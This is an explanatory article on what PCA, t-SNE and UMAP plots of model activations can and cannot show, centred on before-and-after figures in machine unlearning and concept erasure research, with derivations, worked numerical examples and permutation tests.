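# What two-dimensional plots of a model's activations can show about changes inside it

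## Plots of a model's activations and what they are used to show

An embedding plot is a two-dimensional scatter plot of a neural network's internal states. Each point stands for one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and readers usually assume that the network represents inputs similarly if their points are close together. Researchers use these plots to get a first look at what a network has learned. They also compare plots made before and after a change to the network, and offer the comparison as evidence that the network has forgotten something, lost a concept or come to represent its inputs differently.

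### Activations

A neural network computes its output through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation for the input. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In most models of interest, this full activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

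Collecting activations requires no training. The researcher runs a set of inputs through the model and records the numbers at the chosen layer. The simplest case is an image classifier, which Pathak and Das (2026), in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, divide into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector, and a classification head, which turns the vector into a score for each class. They record the vector that passes between the two. Every projection starts from a table of such vectors, with one row per input and one column for each number in the vector.

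Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a vector for each token at every layer, so researchers must also choose which vectors to use. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes recording the vectors for all tokens at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Others keep one vector per text. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) represent a whole biography by the last-layer vector that BERT, an older language model from Google, computes for a marker at the start of the text.

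Researchers also choose which point within a layer to plot. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as adding two outputs to the vector it receives, first from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then from a small network (the MLP). Its plot of "layer 16" shows only the MLP's output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) instead plots hidden states, the running sum that one layer passes to the next. Two plots of the same layer may therefore show different vectors, and the terms used don't make clear which, because papers refer to activations as features, representations, hidden states or embeddings more or less interchangeably.

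Nobody can view points in 4,096 dimensions directly. A scatter plot of two raw coordinates would leave out the other 4,094, there are more than eight million pairs to choose from, and a single coordinate seldom represents anything a person could name. Researchers therefore use a projection, a method that computes two new coordinates for each point from all the old ones. Many such methods exist, and the 2025 review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* calls the field "large and fragmented" and finds that it has left practitioners without clear guidance. Three methods produced nearly all the figures discussed here.

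### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction in the full space along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. A point's positions along these two directions are its coordinates in the plot. The plot doesn't show differences between points in directions at right angles to both.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) works from neighbours instead. It determines which points lie near each other in the full space and then shifts the points about on the page until, as far as possible, the same ones lie near each other there. The axes of the finished plot have no meaning of their own.

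UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each point to a set number of its nearest neighbours in the full space. It then places the points on the page, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Its plots look much like those from t-SNE.

None of the three methods uses labels in its standard form. Each places the points without information about which photographs show frogs or which biographies describe women, and the researcher adds the colours afterwards.

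### Unlearning and concept erasure

Machine unlearning is one of two lines of research that rely on these plots more than most. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data, called the forget set. The rest of the data is the retain set. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the demand for unlearning to privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation. With language models, the aim is often to remove private or harmful knowledge.

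The surest way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. Researchers usually judge unlearning methods against this retrained model, but retraining takes as much compute as the original training run, or nearly as much. Most research therefore concerns methods that need less compute and edit the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

An edited model that matches a retrained one may still classify much of the forget set correctly. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues removed 30% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, drawn evenly from all the classes. The retrained network still classified 59.1% of the removed photographs correctly, almost the same as its 59.7% on test photographs. It had learned what the classes look like from the remaining photographs, so an edited model that got all the removed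 ones wrong would not match it.

In class unlearning, by contrast, the forget set is an entire class. A model that has never seen the label "frog" in training does not learn to output it, so its accuracy on frogs is zero. An edited model can also reach zero accuracy with a much smaller change. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, point out that lowering one number in the final layer, the bias for the forgotten class, can stop a classifier from naming the class while leaving its activations largely unchanged. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from a deeper change, which is the main reason researchers in this field look at activations.

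Some researchers define successful forgetting without using a retrained model for comparison. Pathak and Das aim to reduce accuracy on a forgotten class to that of random guessing, which is one in ten if there are ten classes. Lin and colleagues, who work with language models too large to retrain, measure how much probability the model still assigns to the original answer.

Concept erasure starts from an attribute, such as gender or race, and does not involve the training data. The aim, in Saillenfest and Lemberger's words, is to change representations so that they are "no longer predictive of the concept", while keeping as much of the other information as possible. One of their datasets consists of 399,423 biographies collected from the web, each with the person's occupation and gender. A probe is a classifier trained on frozen activations to find out what can be read from them. A probe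 trained on the unmodified BERT vectors predicted gender correctly 99.4% of the time, against 53.5% for guessing. Erasure succeeds to the extent that a new probe, trained on the modified vectors, does no better than guessing. The result depends on the kind of probe, because a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and a small neural network may still detect information that a linear probe misses.

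(The term has a second use. In work on text-to-image models, such as *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), erasing a concept means making the model stop drawing it, whether the concept is dogs or the look of crayon.)

The two standards are easy to confuse because the plots look alike, but a model can meet one and fail the other. Unlearning means removing the influence of certain data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data, whereas erasure means making an attribute impossible to predict from the activations better than chance. A network that has never seen a frog still computes activations for photographs of frogs, and these may well differ from its activations for ships because frogs and ships look different. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) shows this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten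 digits: in the t-SNE plot of the retrained model, the forgotten digit still forms a compact cluster. That model has unlearned the digit by definition, yet the digit remains easy to tell apart from the others. Conversely, vectors from which no probe can predict gender are still influenced by all the text that trained the model.

### The usual before-and-after figure

The simplest figure has two panels, which plot the model's activations on the same inputs before and after the change. For class unlearning, the forgotten class has a contrasting colour, such as red among blue. For erasure, each value of the attribute has its own colour. The colours form separate groups in the first panel and mix in the second, and the caption or text describes the mixing as success.

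In a typical case, Pathak and Das made ResNet-18, a common image classifier, unlearn the airplane class, one of ten in CIFAR-10. In their t-SNE plot, the airplanes form a compact cluster before unlearning and scatter afterwards, partly overlapping with other vehicles. According to the caption, the "after" panel is on the left. Saillenfest and Lemberger's figures show the same pattern for gender, but with the "before" panel on the left. They write that groups that could be told apart before erasure become "indistinguishable" after it.

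Many figures depart from this form, sometimes in ways that change what the plot shows. *Probing then Editing* (2025) colours its points by the class the model predicts, so the forgotten class's colour would vanish as soon as the model stopped predicting that class, even if no point had moved. *MeGU* (2026) applies t-SNE to the model's predictions, so its plot gives no direct evidence about activations in earlier layers. Lin and colleagues plot the original model's activations on the forget set in cyan and the edited model's in red. In their plot, separation counts as success and overlap as failure, the reverse of the usual reading.

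Researchers disagree about what a good result looks like even when they use similar plots. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows four classes in a PCA plot, with dots for retained images and crosses for images to be forgotten. After unlearning, the crosses have moved out of the core of their classes, which the paper treats as a good sign. Yu and colleagues make a similar t-SNE plot of retained and forgotten images from six classes. A competing method moves the forgotten images far from their classes, which they criticize as "severe over-forgetting" because the same images stay near their classes in the retrained model. A reader could not choose between these two interpretations without the retrained model's panel.

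Papers also differ in how much they rely on these plots as evidence. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes its t-SNE plot as an illustration and "not a formal basis for the paper's claims", which rest on measurements. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* follows its PCA plots with distances computed between the groups of activations, because two components capture only the directions of largest variance. Hatami and colleagues in effect call t-SNE only a qualitative diagnostic, since it does not faithfully preserve the overall geometry, but their caption still counts the lower visual separability of the forgotten class in their method's favour. The vision transformer benchmark likewise introduces its plots as qualitative, then finds in them "a strong indication" that the model has become less confident about the forgotten images.

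Lin and colleagues go further, writing that the separation in their plot "confirms that our method effectively removes the sensitive information from the feature space". The separation shows only that the activations moved. Adding the same vector to every activation would also move the red points away from the cyan ones, but it would remove no information, because the differences between inputs would be unchanged. The text-to-image study makes a similar inference when it says that its t-SNE plots "further substantiate the efficacy" of its method, although it also reports quantitative results.

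Separation in a plot is more informative than mixing. If points of two colours form separate groups, and the projection had no access to the labels, then something in the activations distinguishes them. But if the colours mix, that does not show that the information is absent. Suppose that gender affects BERT's vectors along only one direction, and that this direction is not one of the two that PCA keeps. The colours will mix thoroughly in the plot, yet a probe that uses the missing direction will predict gender without error. So when a paper uses two panels to show that information has gone from a model, the reader needs to check whether the second panel would have looked different if the information were still there.

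## First step: state the claim and what a plot could say about it

"The model no longer has X" can mean at least seven things, and a plot gives direct evidence about only a few of them. The reader has to work out which one the author means before judging whether the second panel would have looked different if the information were still there.

### What "the model no longer has X" can mean

Authors need to define X before anything else. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that are usually both called "unlearning". "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole pattern that those examples represent, including instances outside the forget set. Untraining allows a model to classify the forgotten examples correctly, as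 the retrained network of Yu and colleagues did, but unlearning does not if the pattern is a whole class.

Once the author has defined X, the claim may be any of these:

- The outputs changed, so the model no longer names the class or gives the answer.
- The groups mix among near neighbours, so an activation's closest neighbours are no more likely than chance to share its label.
- No linear classifier recovers X from the activations better than guessing.
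- No classifier of any kind recovers X better than guessing.
- The representation matches that of a retrained model.
- The model no longer uses X to compute its outputs.
- The model cannot relearn X quickly.

Training only a classifier's last layer, like lowering one bias, can change its outputs without changing its earlier activations. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training only the last layer, using images from nine of the ten classes. Accuracy on the tenth class fell from 94.0% to zero, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 93.2%. The earlier layers kept their weights, so plots of their activations before and after would have been identical.

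In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call a set of vectors "guarded" for an attribute, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in that class predicts the attribute better than always guessing its most common value. After they guarded a set of word vectors against linear classifiers, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network was right 85.0% of the time. Nobody can try every classifier, so experiments can refute the claim that none would succeed but can't fully confirm it.

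Even if that claim were true, the model might differ from a retrained one, still use X and relearn it quickly. Suppose someone edits a language model to overwrite the last token's vector at layer 16 with zeros, and the researcher records that vector. The outputs change, the recorded points all coincide, and no classifier can recover anything from them. But a retrained model would not produce zeros. The other tokens' vectors at layer 16 still carry what the earlier layers computed, and attention in later layers can bring it back to the last token, so the outputs may still depend on X. A little training of those later layers might then restore the lost ability.

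The edit is artificial, but information does spread in this way. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) paired images with copies that had a visual cue removed, such as the background behind a bird. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. This reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but often not in late layers, because the cue's influence no longer depended on that location.

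Even if we recorded the whole layer, failing to predict gender from it would not show that the model's output is independent of gender. A layer could hold a single number that is 1 if a person's gender is the usual one for their occupation and 0 otherwise. If women and men are equally likely to have an occupation that is usual for their gender, the number doesn't help predict gender. Yet changing only the gender in a biography flips the number, so any output that depends on the number also depends on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warn that a dataset as a whole may be guarded for gender while gender remains recoverable within a subgroup, such as the nurses.

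The activations of a model retrained without a class can still reveal that class in photographs, as they did with handwritten digits in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of retrained CIFAR-10 models, and the probes recognised the class missing from those models' training 77.4% of the time. A model from which no probe could recover the class would therefore not match the retrained ones. The information comes from the photograph, because the input to a deterministic model constrains all its later activations, as *Before the Choice* (2026) notes.

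### Why separation is evidence

For PCA, the argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be an activation, m the average activation, and v₁ and v₂ the directions of PCA's two axes. The point's coordinates in the plot are

z₁ = v₁·(x − m) and z₂ = v₂·(x − m).

Suppose that the line az₁ + bz₂ = c separates the red points from the blue ones. Substituting the two definitions gives

w·(x − m) = c, where w = av₁ + bv₂.

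This is the equation of a hyperplane, the flat boundary of a linear classifier in the full activation space. A point lies on the red side of the hyperplane exactly when its image lies on the red side of the line. If the line classifies 95% of the points correctly, so does the hyperplane, and the best linear classifier in the full space may do better.

In one respect, a line that separates the points in the plot is better evidence than a hyperplane fitted in the full space. With 2,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate the points perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit to those same points doesn't show that the activations reflect the labels. A line in a plane can almost never separate that many randomly labeled points.

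The algebra does not apply to t-SNE and UMAP, because their coordinates are not weighted sums of the original numbers. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove that t-SNE can make one of two classes with the same centre visible, provided that one is between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. No hyperplane separates such classes, so a gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't show that a linear classifier would work. Gao and colleagues write beside their t-SNE plot that the forgotten class "remains linearly separable". This is correct, but the evidence comes from their linear probe, which classified 92.5% of that class correctly after the same kind of unlearning.

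A t-SNE or UMAP plot can show that activations and labels are statistically dependent. Because neither method uses labels in its standard form, labels that had nothing to do with the activations would have nothing to do with the positions either, and any reassignment of colours among the points would be as likely as the actual one. A researcher can test this by shuffling:

1. Choose a score for how well the colours separate, such as the share of points whose nearest neighbour in the plot has the same colour.
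2. Compute the score for the real colours.
3. Leave the points where they are, shuffle the colours at random and compute the score again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real colours, add one and divide by 1,000.

The result is a p-value, which is 0.001 if no shuffle does as well as the real colours. In that case, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that activations and labels are independent. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a classifier's error rate, with a threshold of 0.05.

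A lemma in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that if features and labels are independent, every classifier has an AUC of exactly 1/2. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A classifier with an AUC reliably above 1/2 is therefore evidence of dependence, even if its only inputs are the two plotted coordinates. Ramdas (2016) similarly notes in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that analysts who check whether a classifier beats guessing are in effect testing whether two groups have the same distribution.

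The shuffling must keep groups in the data intact. For example, if a researcher plots every token of every text, tokens from the same text will tend to lie together and share a colour. Shuffling labels token by token breaks up these groups, so almost any labelling of the texts would look significant. The labels should be shuffled among whole texts instead.

### What can undermine the evidence from separation

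Some projections do use labels. *DeepView* (2019), a method for drawing a classifier's decision boundaries, builds on UMAP with a "discriminative" projection that takes class information into account. Labels can also enter before the projection. *InfoCIR* (2026), an image-search tool, filters the vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, before running UMAP, because the raw vectors often overlapped between classes. The stated aim is to improve "class-level separability", so gaps in the plot partly reflect the filter. If either step uses labels, a valid label-shuffling test has to repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle.

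Labels can also influence a plot through the researcher's choices. Suppose someone tries 20 combinations of layer, random seed and perplexity (the t-SNE setting for roughly how many neighbours count for each point) and publishes the plot whose colours separate most clearly. If the labels were meaningless and the 20 plots independent, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A fair test recolours all 20 plots for each shuffle of the labels and keeps the best score. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections both to explore data and to confirm claims, in ways that "may lead to bias or spurious interpretations".

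Confounds are harder to deal with, because the association is real but concerns something other than X. If the texts in the forget set are longer than the others, the colours may separate because of length. *Detecting Galaxy Tidal Features Using Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) presents a UMAP plot of about 44,000 galaxy images in which those likely to show tidal features (the debris of galactic encounters) lie mostly on the left, but so do galaxies that fill more of the image. The paper acknowledges that its classifier may be favouring large, bright galaxies. With text, a researcher can match the groups for length before plotting, or shuffle labels only among texts of similar length.

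The width of a gap is also a poor guide to how well classifiers can separate the groups. *UnProjection* (2021) compared plots of two classes of handwritten digits, in which UMAP left a wide gap between the classes and t-SNE a narrow one. The study then mapped locations in each plot back to the original space and used several classifiers to label the results. The boundary was sharp in the t-SNE plot, but in the UMAP plot the classifiers gave conflicting labels to parts of the space between the groups. An informal test in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) suggests something similar. Colleagues looked at plots of four networks, three with accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%, and identified the weak one only about half the time. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but poor given the large difference in accuracy.

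Separation also does not show that the model uses the information. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured both how accurately a linear method could recover relations such as "a robin is a bird" and how strongly the directions it found influenced the model's word predictions. For Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, accuracy was often reasonable but the influence was weak. An earlier method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the researchers who introduced amnesic probing in 2021 concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

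### Why mixing is not evidence of absence

The plotted coordinates are computed from the activations, so whatever a classifier can learn about X from the plot, a suitable classifier could also learn from the activations. How well the colours separate therefore sets a lower limit on how well X can be recovered from the full space. If the colours mix completely, that limit is chance accuracy, which we could have assumed without a plot. Mixing doesn't set an upper limit, because gender, for instance, could still be fully recoverable along a direction that PCA left out.

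A before-and-after pair of plots can support a weaker conclusion. If the colours separate in the first PCA plot and mix in the second, X no longer accounts for much of the variation along the two main directions. The representation has changed, but X may still be fully recoverable from it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally large classes of activations in 1,000 dimensions. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The class averages differ by 4 along one direction and are equal in all the others. The best linear classifier uses only a point's position along that one direction. Its boundary is halfway between the averages, 2 standard deviations from each, so 97.7% of each class falls on the correct side.

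t-SNE and UMAP start from distances, and here the distances contain much less information about class:

| Squared distance between two points | Average |
|---|---|
| Same class | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 |
| Different classes | 2,000 + 4² = 2,016 |

The squared distance also varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 89 (the square root of 8 × 1,000), more than five times the difference between the averages. A point is closer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class only about 56% of the time. A single distance is therefore almost useless for telling the classes apart, but a vote among many neighbours does better because small differences add up.

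Arora and colleagues prove that t-SNE separates the classes in data of this kind with high probability if the averages are far enough apart. The required distance grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which is 5.6 for 1,000 dimensions, before constant and logarithmic factors. The distance here is 4, so the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out that t-SNE would separate these classes.

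PCA initially works well. The variance along the class direction is 5, with 1 coming from the noise and 4 from the gap between the averages. The variance is 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. With a few thousand points, PCA's first axis will lie close to the class direction, and the plot will show two groups.

If we add two more directions, each with a variance of 100 unrelated to class, PCA will use those two as its axes. The class direction will drop to third place, and the colours will mix. In a language model, the new directions might reflect the length or topic of the text. The best linear classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, since it can give them zero weight. Distances become even less useful for a typical pair of points, because the difference between the averages is still 16 but the standard deviation rises to about 410. An edit that only added these two directions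 would make the two clear groups disappear from a PCA plot without removing any information about class.

Statisticians have known for decades that PCA can miss groups in this way. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (Scrucca, 2015) repeats a simulation that Chang published in 1983, with 300 points from two groups in 15 dimensions. The first two principal components show no sign of the groups, which appear only in a plot of the first component against the last, the direction in which the points vary least. Real data can behave similarly. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) analysed the activity of 12,582 genes in 44 samples from two types of leukaemia, and the second component, not the first, separated the types perfectly. If another large source of variation had pushed that component to third place, the usual two-dimensional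 plot would not have shown the separation.

Different sets of activations can also produce similar plots. Yu and colleagues call it "evident" from their t-SNE plot that their edited model's features closely resemble those of the retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. Of the unlearning methods it compares, SCRUB produces the t-SNE plot most like the retrained model's. A linear probe also recovers the forgotten class about equally often from the two models, 46.0% of the time after SCRUB and 45.1% after retraining. But on images of that class, SCRUB's activations score only 0.517 for similarity to those of retrained models on CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, while separately retrained models score 0.800 against each other.

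## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

PCA preserves the overall spread of the points, while t-SNE and UMAP preserve neighbourhoods but distort larger distances. The same activations can therefore produce very different plots.

### PCA

PCA takes four steps:

1. Compute the average activation m and subtract it from every activation, which centres the data at zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, where n is the number of points. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the variance of the points along v.
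3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue λ, equal to the variance along it. The two with the largest eigenvalues are v₁ and v₂.
4. Plot each point at z₁ and z₂, its positions along v₁ and v₂.

PCA involves no randomness, but the sign of each axis is arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same plot. Two points can be closer together in the plot than in the full space, but never farther apart.

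Papers often report the share of variance explained by each axis. For the whole plot, the share is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This share varies widely between datasets. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, the first two components explained 6.6% of the variance in language-model vectors for 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia, but 49.1% in measurements of mouse brain cells.

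The share of variance can be much higher for activations inside language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The first component alone accounted for 92.7% of the variance at layer 3 and over 90% through layer 7, but only 6.0% after the model's final normalization step. In copies of the model with random weights, it accounted for about 4% to 5% throughout.

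A high share of the variance may come from only a few points with enormous values. Suppose 1,000 activations in 1,000 dimensions have a variance of 1 in each dimension. Setting one coordinate to 1,000 in ten of them raises that coordinate's variance to about 9,900, which is 91% of the total. PCA's first axis will then separate those ten points from the other 990 and show almost nothing else.

Some models have activations like this. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models with such large values in their middle layers, it takes only one or two components to capture 50% to 90% of the variance there. It takes hundreds in models whose values grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B. Not every model has this problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single dimension held about 9% of the variance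 on average, and between 1% and 17% in individual models.

The explained share also doesn't measure how well the plot preserves information about any particular label. In the previous section's worked example, the only direction that distinguished the classes accounted for less than 1% of the variance.

### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine that each point i picks one other point at random as its neighbour, with nearer points more likely. The probability that it picks j is

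p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two activations in the full space and the sum runs over every point except i. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Researchers choose one perplexity for the whole dataset, and the program searches for the width σᵢ that gives each point that perplexity. The perplexity of a point's probabilities is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is their entropy in bits. If a point has equal probabilities for 30 neighbours and zero for all other points, its perplexity is 30. Points in crowded regions generally get smaller widths than points in sparse regions. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) gives 30 or 50 as the usual default.

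The program then averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. Averaging also ensures that each point's values total at least 1/(2n), so even an outlier noticeably affects the layout.

The plotted positions yᵢ have probabilities of their own:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different points. This uses a heavy-tailed curve instead of a Gaussian because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can all be the same distance from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. If near neighbours are to stay near, moderately distant points have to move much farther out, and the heavy tail allows this. The Gaussian exp(−r²) falls to 1% of its peak at a distance r of 2.1, whereas 1/(1 + r²) reaches 1% only at 9.9.

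t-SNE looks for positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the q values are from the p values:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE is better at keeping true neighbours together than at preventing false ones, because its loss penalises the two errors unequally. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, neighbours that the plot has pulled apart, adds 0.23 to the loss. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, non-neighbours that the plot has put together, contributes −0.02. The second error raises the loss only indirectly, because the q values add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others.

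The program starts with the points in a small cloud and reduces the loss by gradient descent, in many small steps. Two points attract each other if their p is larger than their q, and repel each other if it is smaller. During the first steps, the program multiplies every p by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. This pulls natural groups into tight clumps, leaving space for the clumps to move past each other. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, while the later default is 12 for 250 steps.

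Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE to save time. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions, and Kobak and Berens reduced theirs to 50. t-SNE can't use any direction that PCA discards.

### Three points worked by hand

Suppose three activations lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, and the perplexity is 1.65. Each point assigns probabilities to the other two. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.72 bits, which gives a perplexity of 1.65. So the program must find a width for each point that gives the nearer of the other two a probability of 0.8.

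The squared distances from A are 1 to B and 9 to C. With a width σ of 1.70, 2σ² is 5.77, so the two exponentials are exp(−1/5.77) = 0.84 and exp(−9/5.77) = 0.21. Dividing each by their sum gives the required 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the results for all three points and the widths needed if C were at 100 instead of 3.

| Point | Picks with 0.8 | Picks with 0.2 | Width, C at 3 | Width, C at 100 |
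|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 1.70 | 60.1 |
| B | A | C | 1.04 | 59.5 |
| C | B | A | 1.34 | 8.5 |

Averaging the two directions means dividing their sum by 2n = 6:

- A and B: (0.8 + 0.8)/6 = 0.267
- B and C: (0.2 + 0.8)/6 = 0.167
- A and C: (0.2 + 0.2)/6 = 0.067

Moving C from 3 to 100 changes the widths but none of these numbers. t-SNE places the points using only these numbers, so its plot can't show which of the two datasets produced it.

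The size of the plot isn't fixed either. If A and B are 2.0 apart, B and C 2.6, and A and C 4.4, the q values match the p values and the loss is zero. But the loss is also zero at distances of 11.1, 14.1 and 22.3, in a plot more than five times as large. (Distances are rounded.) Which plot the program produces depends on where it starts.

With more than three points, the probabilities do reflect the relative distances of a point's near neighbours. But multiplying every distance by ten still multiplies every width by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged. An edit that shrank all of a model's activations to a tenth of their size would therefore produce the same t-SNE plot, given the same starting layout. Moving one well-separated group farther from the others would also change almost nothing if the group had many more members than the perplexity, because the probabilities between groups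 would already be close to zero.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, justify their method with a good deal of topology, but what the program does is build a weighted graph and draw it. It builds the graph in three steps:

1. Find each point's k nearest neighbours in the full space. The setting for k is n_neighbors, which is 15 by default.
2. Give the link from i to each neighbour j the weight w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ). Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and the program chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, or 3.9 for k = 15. The link to the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is.
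3. Combine the two directions into wᵢⱼ = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j)·w(j→i). If both weights are 0.5, the result is 0.75.

To draw the graph, UMAP measures the closeness of two plotted points at distance r by Φ = 1/(1 + a·r²ᵇ), which is t-SNE's curve when a and b are both 1. It goes through the links repeatedly, selecting each with a probability equal to its weight. When it selects a link, it moves the two ends closer together, in the direction that increases log Φ. It then picks other points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them, in the direction that increases log(1 − Φ). Because it samples these points, it doesn't have to compute a push for every pair.

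The min_dist setting determines a and b, which the program chooses by fitting Φ to a curve that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then decays exponentially. Lower values let linked points pack more tightly. McInnes and colleagues call the setting "essentially aesthetic". The n_neighbors setting matters more because it changes the graph itself. Small values bring out fine detail but may break the data into many pieces and make random noise look like structure. Large values show broader structure and average out the detail.

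The weights turn out to matter less than the formulas suggest. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the sampling procedure minimises on average and found that it differs from the loss in the original paper. The pushes are far weaker than the published formula implies. As a result, UMAP aims for a closeness of about

w / (w + 5 × 3.9/n)

between two points whose link has weight w, at the default settings. With 10,000 points, that is 0.998 for a weight of 1 and 0.98 for a weight of 0.1, so the program tries to put both pairs almost equally close. Pairs without a link have a target of zero. UMAP thus retains which points are neighbours but discards most of the information about how near they are.

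Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from roundworm cells by reversing the weights, so that a point's most distant neighbour in the graph had the strongest link. The plot looked much the same, and they thought it was slightly better.

### Why the starting layout matters

t-SNE and UMAP pull together only points that are near neighbours. If two groups have no neighbours in common, nothing pulls them into a particular arrangement, so their relative positions depend largely on where they started. Gradient descent stops when small moves no longer lower the loss, even if a completely different arrangement would have a lower loss.

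Kobak and Linderman showed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) that the starting layout can change the final plot. They used 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when they started from a layout that already reflected the data. t-SNE started from the PCA plot, shrunk to a tiny size, and UMAP from the output of Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that computes coordinates directly from the neighbour graph.

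They then ran both methods on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. For each collection, the table gives the correlation between distances in the plot and distances in the original data, and the correlation between points' coordinates in a plot of a subsample and their coordinates in a plot of the full collection.

| Method and start | Distances, plot against data | Positions, subsample against full data |
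|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The points' starting positions affected the plots much more than the choice of method did. Even with good starting positions, distances in the plot of the third collection correlated with the real distances at only about 0.3.

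Most t-SNE programs now take their starting positions from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024), and UMAP uses Laplacian eigenmaps by default. Older t-SNE figures often used random starting positions. If a caption doesn't say which starting positions were used, readers can't tell how much the arrangement of clusters means.

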